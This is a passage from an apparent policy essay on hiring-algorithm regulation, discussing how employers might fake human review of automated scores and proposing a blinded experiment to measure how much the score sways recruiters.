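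The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If careful advisory use carries the same duties as an automated gate, an employer has less reason to pay for careful recruiters. Rebutting the presumption for all 120 applicants below 70% would take ten hours of reading, at five minutes a file. The company might spend much less time if it accepted that the score mattered, sent 120 standard explanations, and reviewed only the files of applicants who asked. It would then have given up most of its human review, and applicants who didn't ask would get none.

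That may still be better for applicants than a pretended review. Only some will ask, but a trained person must look at the evidence for each one who does. How much this helps depends on whether people with a good case know to ask, so the explanation matters. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the rules, argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it.

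Laws that exempt human decisions altogether have the opposite problem, because they give employers a strong reason to make a superficial review look thorough. Under California's test, an employer that can show human involvement avoids the notices, opt-outs and appeals that Zweifel-Keegan describes. An employer in Colorado gains a similar advantage by rebutting the presumption. A company could have recruiters tick a box saying "I reviewed the full file", keep each file open for a minimum time, or override a few scores a month to create a record of disagreement. Overrides are especially poor evidence of a thorough review, because a bad reviewer can override as many scores as a good one.

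Thornhill proposes requiring records of what the reviewer considered. These are harder to fake than a tick box, though software can also write plausible notes. Consumer groups also wanted more protection. In October, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its draft.

An employer could produce better evidence by hiding the score from its recruiter for a random selection of applications. It would then compare how often the recruiter rejects low-scoring applicants in each group:

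$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{score shown})-\Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{score hidden})$$

If the recruiter rejects 90% of these applications with the score on the screen and 75% without it, the score changes the outcome for at least 15 in every 100. If the rates match for low, middle and high scores, the employer has a good argument that its recruiter decides independently. The comparison needs enough applications, since with only 20 in each group a difference of 15 points could easily be chance. It also doesn't measure whether the recruiter's decisions are good.
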